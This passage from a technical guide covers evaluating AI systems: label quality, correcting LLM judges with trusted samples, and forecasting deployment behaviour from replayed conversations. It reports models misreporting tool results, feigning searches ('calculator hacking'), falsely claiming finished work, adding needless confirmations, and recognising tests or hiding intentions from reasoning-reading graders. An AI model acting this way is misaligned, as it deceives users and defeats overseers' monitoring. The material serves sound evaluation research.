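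Counting hospital visits would be simpler, but it would mislead in the same way as counting phone calls. *AI Evals* similarly warns that a log entry showing that a booking tool ran doesn't prove that the patient has an appointment, so reviewers should check for the appointment itself.

Laboratory tests are more objective, but they may capture only part of what the label means. A troponin test detects damage to the heart muscle, so a positive result is strong evidence that someone with chest pain needed care. A negative result doesn't show that they could have waited, because a blood clot in the lung can also cause chest pain. Also, doctors order the test only for patients they are already worried about.

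If the company can't trace every sender, it should trace a random subset, which would include both messages the staff agreed on and messages they didn't. Tracing only the messages they disagreed on would miss the mistakes they all made. At 15 minutes per sender, tracing 400 people would take 100 hours.

The company should keep the original label next to the outcome. Suppose a message gives no hint of danger, even with the record open, but the sender has a stroke that evening. The software's "not urgent" was wrong, and the true error rate should include it. But engineers probably can't prevent such errors by improving the model. They would need new information, perhaps from a follow-up question.

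Outcomes have several limitations:

- **Delay.** A week may be enough for an infection, but a breast lump can take a year, as it did for some of the ultrasound labels in the hospital study.
- **Missing people.** Suppose the company phones 400 senders, 360 answer, and 4 of those needed care. If none of the other 40 needed care, the rate is 1%. If all of them did, it is 11%. Some may not have answered because they were in hospital, so staff should look for them in the records.
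- **Treatment.** Suppose a nurse sees an alert and calls in a patient with a dangerous infection, who gets antibiotics and recovers quickly. A reviewer who looks only at how the patient fared might call the alert a false alarm, when in fact the alert worked. The company should therefore rely on what doctors found when the patient arrived.

Follow-up can change outcomes too. If the company phones people on the same day, it will find some who still need help and will have to help them, so it should record each person's condition at the time of the call.

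### Following up only flagged cases

Clinics learn most about the patients they are worried about. If software flags a message, a nurse calls the sender and records what was wrong, but the sender of an unflagged message may never hear from anyone. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 messages, and 100 of the senders need care that day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 300 | 9,700 |
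| Needed care that day | 60 | 40 |
| Didn't need care | 240 | 9,660 |

If the company follows up only the 300 flagged messages, it can correctly calculate the precision of the alerts, 60 / 300 = 20%. But the software caught every urgent case the company knows about, so sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 60%. Specificity appears to be zero, since every non-urgent case the company knows about was a false alarm. The true figure is 9,660 / 9,900, or 97.6%.

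Complaints help only a little. If 5 of the 40 missed patients complain, apparent sensitivity falls to 60 / 65, or 92%.

The company can correct this by also following up a random sample of unflagged messages. If it traces 970 of the 9,700 and finds 4 people who needed care, each represents ten such people, so it estimates that the software missed 40 and caught 60% of those who needed care. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 4 cases, with a 95% range of about 37% to 85%, but even the top of the range is well below the apparent 100%.

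Biopsies can create the same problem in medical imaging. They are good evidence about the patients who have them, but doctors mainly biopsy people whose scans look suspicious. A dataset of only biopsied patients will therefore contain few of the cancers that nobody suspected.

### Correcting an LLM judge with a small trusted sample

An LLM judge can grade thousands of messages cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Nurses are more trustworthy but can read far fewer. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines the two:

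corrected estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on a random subset

Suppose an LLM judge decides whether the chatbot's software labelled each of 10,000 messages correctly, and nurses check a random 500 of them.

| | All 10,000 | Random 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrong, according to the judge | 600 (6.0%) | 28 (5.6%) |
| Software wrong, according to nurses | Unknown | 40 (8.0%) |

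On the subset, the judge's error rate is 2.4 points lower than the nurses'. Adding that difference to the judge's overall figure gives 6.0 + (8.0 − 5.6) = 8.4%.

The result is higher than the nurses' own 8.0% because the judge found a lower error rate in the 500-message subset than in the messages overall. That suggests the subset happened to be slightly easier than usual, and PPI adjusts for this. Some versions of the formula take the judge's first average only over messages that only the judge labelled, but here that would change the result by 0.02 points.

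Suppose the judge also found 24 of the 40 errors that the nurses found in the subset. The nurses' labels alone give an estimate of 8.0%, plus or minus 2.4 points, while PPI gives 8.4%, plus or minus 1.8. PPI is more precise because it also uses the judge's labels, and it uses the nurses' labels to remove the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, meaning that it would be right on average if the company repeated the process many times.

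Basic PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is bad enough. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by setting the judge's weight based on the data.

The judge in this example agrees with the nurses on 480 of the 500 messages, or 96%, and its kappa is 0.69. Using the judge's 6.0% without correction is still risky, though many teams would do so. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that used biased judges to compare groups with no real difference between them. A sound test at the usual threshold would report a difference 5% of the time. With yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the number of false findings, but in one case the false-finding rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

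With graded scores, false findings were most common when the judge's agreement with people was around 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures. This is probably because a judge with little random error scores so consistently that a steady bias, such as a preference for long answers, produces a statistically significant difference where there is no real one.

Arawjo recommends correcting the judge's scores however high the agreement is, and sets some conditions:

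- A computer should choose the items for human labelling at random.
- The team should improve the judge's instructions on separate items. Even rewording a prompt after glancing at a few disagreements makes the judge look better on those items than it will on others.
- Each version or group in a comparison should have at least 30 human labels.

Thirty messages are far too few for the chatbot. If it is wrong 8% of the time, there is about an 8% chance that 30 random messages will contain no errors. A judge that agrees with people on all 30 items could still be wrong on nearly 10% of items overall, and PPI would not correct for this. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items, one where the judge is slightly too harsh and one where it is slightly too lenient, and saying so in the results.

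The company shouldn't reuse an old correction for new software, because an LLM judge may detect one model's mistakes and miss another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested two judges on two models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler scored each judge by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

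Reusing one model's correction for another can make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing the correction produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The company should therefore have nurses check a fresh random sample each time it changes its software.

PPI also can't correct the nurses' mistakes, because it treats their labels as the truth. If the nurses read only the messages and miss the same patients, the corrected figure will leave those patients out too. More nurse labels would make the figure more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

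The trusted labels can also come from what happened to the senders, rather than from opinions. Suppose the company traces the 500 senders and learns that the software was wrong about 50 of them, or 10.0%. The formula then gives 6.0 + (10.0 − 5.6) = 10.4%, two points higher than the estimate based on the nurses' labels. The method can also correct an estimate based on human labels. Nurses could label 5,000 messages in place of the LLM judge, and the company could follow up a random 500 as the trusted sample.

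Some methods try to correct labels without a trusted sample. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates error rates by comparing several imperfect labellers. It must assume that their errors are independent after accounting for features of the text, such as difficulty. That assumption is often doubtful for people with the same training or for similar language models. When it is doubtful, the paper recommends using a trusted sample if the team can get one.

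### How many trusted labels a judge can save

A judge saves fewer trusted labels than its accuracy might suggest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives the limit for right-or-wrong scores. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, no unbiased correction based only on these scores can make each trusted label worth more than 1 / (1 − r²) labels, however many items the judge grades.

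In the chatbot example, r² is about 0.49, which gives a limit of 1.95. The 500 trusted labels are equivalent to about 930 when the judge grades 10,000 messages, and would be equivalent to only about 975 if it graded a million.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that r² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels the team needs.

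A judge's high agreement rate doesn't guarantee an accurate score or any saving, because a good model makes few mistakes and the judge has to find them without making many of its own. If the model is right 92% of the time, a judge that approves everything is also right 92% of the time but provides no information.

A weaker judge can also rank better models in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets everything right that the judge would, plus some questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real models also miss some questions that the judge gets right. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to grade ten leading models on a multiple-choice test, the order changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse.

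In their experiments, the saving nearly always stayed below a factor of two and was often much smaller. The main exception came when the strongest models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The models tested are now old, but the proof applies to any judge that is no more accurate than the system it grades.

The limit on the saving is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from a factor of two to four. The chatbot's judge is wrong on 4% of messages and the software on 8%, so the higher limit applies, but the actual saving is still just under two.

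The company could make the judge's task easier by giving it information that the software can't have, such as the sender's medical record from the following week. The judge could then look for a diagnosis instead of guessing from a message. The judge would still miss people who went to another hospital or never saw a doctor, so the company would need to phone a random sample of senders and use their answers to correct the judge.

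## Checking the dataset against what happens in deployment

Once the chatbot company has drawn a random sample and checked its labels, it can test whether the software's scores on the dataset match its performance in real use. Before release, the company uses the dataset to forecast how often the software will be wrong. After release, it labels a random sample of real messages in the same way and compares the software's error rate on them with the forecast.

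Suppose the software gets 80 of 1,000 test messages wrong, so the company forecasts an error rate of 8%. In the first month of use, it gets 60 of 500 randomly chosen messages wrong, or 12%. If the real error rate were the same for both sets, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time, so the test was probably too easy. If the company had checked only 100 messages from that month, the same gap would appear by chance about one time in six.

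The company should write down the forecast before release, along with the labelling procedure, the dates of the later sample and the size of gap that would count as a failure. Otherwise it could pick the week that best fits the forecast, or adjust its LLM judge until the results match. It should also record any change to the software during the sampling period, because the forecast applies only to the version the company tested.

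### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A new model has no conversations of its own before release, so a developer can give it someone else's. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this with the GPT-5 series of models behind ChatGPT. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
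2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for an LLM judge, or grader, for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

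Researchers at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine included inventing facts and misreporting tool results.

Their sampling frame left out business customers, people who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and every conversation with an attached file. If a model misbehaves more often when it reads attachments, neither the forecast nor the later check would reveal it.

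### Where the forecasts worked and failed

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

The Challenging Prompts test covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%).

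The whole difference comes from five cases, three of them about extremist content. Every model scored perfectly on extremism in Challenging Prompts, so those prompts couldn't show which model was worse. A random sample of real conversations was more informative, even though extremist replies were very rare in it.

Forecasting the exact rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off:

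| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invents facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of misreporting tools more than tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But the simulation also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth.

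The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Across all 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming no change. They were closer to the observed counts in 11 categories, but their average score for fit was slightly worse.

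OpenAI puts more weight on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer than a no-change forecast in eight of them. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed. Among the other nine, the simulation was closer in only three. It seems useful as a warning of large changes, but a team should also calculate the no-change forecast, which takes almost no work, and check which has been more accurate in the past.

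Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After GPT-5.4 came out, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison. The simulation beat the Challenging Prompts rate estimates in 7 of 9 content categories with the first forecasts, 8 with the second and 6 after the corrections. The researchers don't treat the final result as confirmation that their method is better. Readers can judge the result only because the team registered each version and published the history.

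### Separating replay errors from changed conversations

A forecast like this can fail because people's conversations have changed or because the replay doesn't reproduce real conditions. Williams and colleagues separated the two by taking a third measurement after release, in which they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / real rate)

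The first factor changes only the conversations. The second keeps the conversations and changes only the conditions, from replay to real use.

Suppose the chatbot company forecasts an error rate of 6%, and the real rate turns out to be 12%. It replays the new messages through its test setup and gets 8%. The factors are 6/8 = 0.75 and 8/12 = 0.67, which multiply to 0.5. Patients are sending somewhat harder messages, and the test setup also understates the software's error rate, perhaps because medical records always load in the test but sometimes fail to load in the clinic. Collecting new messages would fix only the first problem.

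For GPT-5.4, the replay caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different software pipeline from the one ChatGPT uses, a problem they have since fixed.

A team can look for replay errors before it releases anything new. The chatbot company could replay last month's messages through its current software and compare the results with what the software did in deployment. If the replay can't reproduce the current error rate, there is little reason to trust its forecast for the next version.

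Replays are harder when the model acts as an agent, because it may edit files, search a company's systems or send messages. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

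To test realism, they showed a third model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Models that recognise tests

A forecast also fails if the model behaves better in conversations it classifies as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%. These tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

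A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it during the task. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the AIME mathematics questions as tests, but mentioned grading or oversight in its written reasoning on only 1.5% of them. The rate was 62% on tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers or users, compared with 0.12% in real conversations and 0.076% in simulated ones. Knowing that a maths question comes from an exam probably doesn't change the answer much, but a test of honesty loses most of its value if the model is honest because it expects a check.

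More recent results with agents are less reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

This complicates the main result, which was that graders found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement could still come from awareness they didn't write down, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

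*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI found more signs of awareness in the successor to GPT-6 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra itself. A replay that seemed real to GPT-5.2 may not seem real to a newer model, so developers need to repeat the realism check with each release.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models.

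Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. WildChat is a rough guide, but better than nothing for someone with no access to the logs.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the forecasts were worst for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, with errors about 37 times those in the other categories. That multiple is hard to reconcile with their average error of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures may use different formulas. The weakness itself is easier to explain, because few people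 in 2023 were asking a chatbot to work through a long task with tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

### When the forecast and the outcome share a grader

OpenAI's comparison used the same graders for the forecast and the real rate. This is sensible because a change of grader could otherwise look like a change in behaviour, but it also means that a match doesn't show the graders are right, since both rates could contain the same grading errors.

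In the notation of the two gaps, the forecast is error(Q, y′) and the rate after release is error(P, y′), where y′ now stands for the grader's labels. The difference between them is the population gap. Comparing them doesn't measure the label gap, which is between the grader's labels and the truth. If a grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can match the rate measured after release exactly, even though both are half the true rate.

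Suppose the chatbot company's LLM judge forecasts an error rate of 6.0%, and after launch it finds errors in 6.2% of messages. The company then traces a random 500 of those senders and learns what they needed:

| | Messages | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrong, according to the judge | 31 | 6.2% |
| Software wrong, according to what senders needed | 50 | 10.0% |
| Real errors that the judge missed | 23 | 4.6% |
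| False alarms from the judge | 4 | 0.8% |

The population gap is 6.2 − 6.0 = 0.2 points, and the label gap is 10.0 − 6.2 = 3.8 points. Without the tracing, the company would have thought its forecast was nearly perfect when it was four points too low. Because most of the error comes from the labels, a better judge or a correction based on the traced sample would help, but new test messages would hardly help.

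Sheahan and Carroll call the rates from real use "ground truth", although these rates also come from the graders' labels. OpenAI had checked its graders against other evidence, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Some graders rely on reading the model's reasoning, so if a new model stopped writing down its intentions, the forecast and the rate measured in real use could both fall while the model deceived people as often as before.

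Two judges from the same family can share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't rule out bias. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 grade 15 models from four companies and worried that it might be "marking its own homework". When they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, the ranking barely changed. But OpenAI made both judges, so both might favour its models.

People can check a sample of the labels instead. As with the chatbot's alerts, they need to read replies that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. Because misbehaviour is so rare, they may have to read many thousands of replies to learn how much of it the grader misses.

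### Finding failures that nobody listed

A forecast covers only the kinds of failure that the team has thought to count. No one had thought to count calculator hacking before it appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that their automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the search after the release.

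A search of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that none occurs in more than about 0.003% of cases, provided that the search catches anything that appears at least ten times. The arithmetic is sound, but their main evidence that the search is that sensitive is calculator hacking. Finding much rarer failures requires other methods, such as deliberately trying to provoke them.

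Users' reactions offer another way to search. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, without giving the models a list of failures to look for. The models then considered whether ChatGPT had caused the change, quoted the evidence and grouped similar problems.

One user asked ChatGPT for a macro to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The code may have looked fine until the user ran it and lost their data. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking permission to continue. A grader that reads one reply at a time, as in the deployment simulation, would probably see nothing wrong with any of them.

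Sheahan found that conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. They are therefore a good place to look for violations, but most could still be elsewhere. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The conversations with worsening mood would then contain less than 10% of all violations.

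Mood is also a poor label in itself. Someone may be upset because the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital, and training the chatbot to avoid upsetting people might make it less likely to give that advice.

When a search finds a new kind of failure, the company should define it, add it to the label scheme, and count how often it occurs in a random sample. The company can also apply the new label to stored conversations from earlier versions to check whether those versions failed in the same way.

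### Keeping the dataset current

The chatbot company should repeat the post-launch comparison, because patients, clinics and medicine keep changing. It could audit 500 random messages every month, with the judge labelling all of them and staff tracing some of the senders.

A check against deployment should spread its sample over the whole month. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions during that time, but a single good week is still weak evidence that a new version is better.

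The audit should also compare groups of patients. Suppose 10% of messages are in Spanish, and the error rate on them doubles from 8% to 16%. The overall rate rises only from 8% to 8.8%, which is easy to miss. A sample of 500 contains about 50 Spanish messages, so the company would expect to see about eight errors in them instead of four, and that difference could easily be chance. To get a larger sample, it can draw extra Spanish messages and weight the results, or combine several months.

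Checking many groups creates false alarms. With 20 groups and the usual 5% threshold, an average of one group a month will look worse even if nothing has changed. A first alarm is a reason to draw a fresh sample from that group before changing anything.

Some events call for action without waiting for the next audit:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new clinic, language or feature | Draw and label messages from the new source |
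| New medical advice or an outbreak | Relabel the stored messages that it affects |
| A revised definition of "urgent" | Relabel the whole test set and keep the old labels |
| New software or a new LLM judge | Check the judge against trusted labels on a fresh random sample |
| An audit result outside the limit set in advance | Replay the audit messages and trace more senders to find the cause |

Once engineers have studied the mistakes in an audit, the audited messages are no longer a fair test of the next version. The company can move them to its practice material and use new ones for the next forecast.

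Each change to the test set should produce a new version and leave the old one intact. A version should include the messages, their sampling weights, the labels, the guidelines, the judge's model and instructions, and the test settings. The settings can also be wrong, as when OpenAI had to revise GPT-6 Astra's scores on its HealthBench medical tests after finding that it had misconfigured the tests.

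Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Suppose the old software had an error rate of 8% on version 1 of the test set, and the new software has 9% on version 2. The new software looks worse until the company runs the old software on version 2 as well:

| Error rate | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 8% | 12% |
| New software | Not tested | 9% |

Version 2 is harder, and the new software makes a quarter fewer mistakes on the same messages. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with its latest scores, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. When it updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it published new results for GPT-6 Astra on the updated versions. Williams and colleagues used recalculated Challenging Prompts scores for GPT-5 because the graders had changed since the model's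 release.

After replacing the old software, the company should therefore keep it working for at least one more version of the test set. If that isn't possible, it should store the old software's answers. The company can rescore stored answers with corrected labels or a new judge, but it can't use them to find out how the old software would have handled new messages.

The company should also record each forecast error rate alongside the actual rate after release. After several releases, this record shows how much margin for error a release decision needs. If actual rates have been up to 1.5 times the forecast, and the company can't accept an error rate above 10%, then a forecast of 8% is too high for release, because the actual rate could be 12%.
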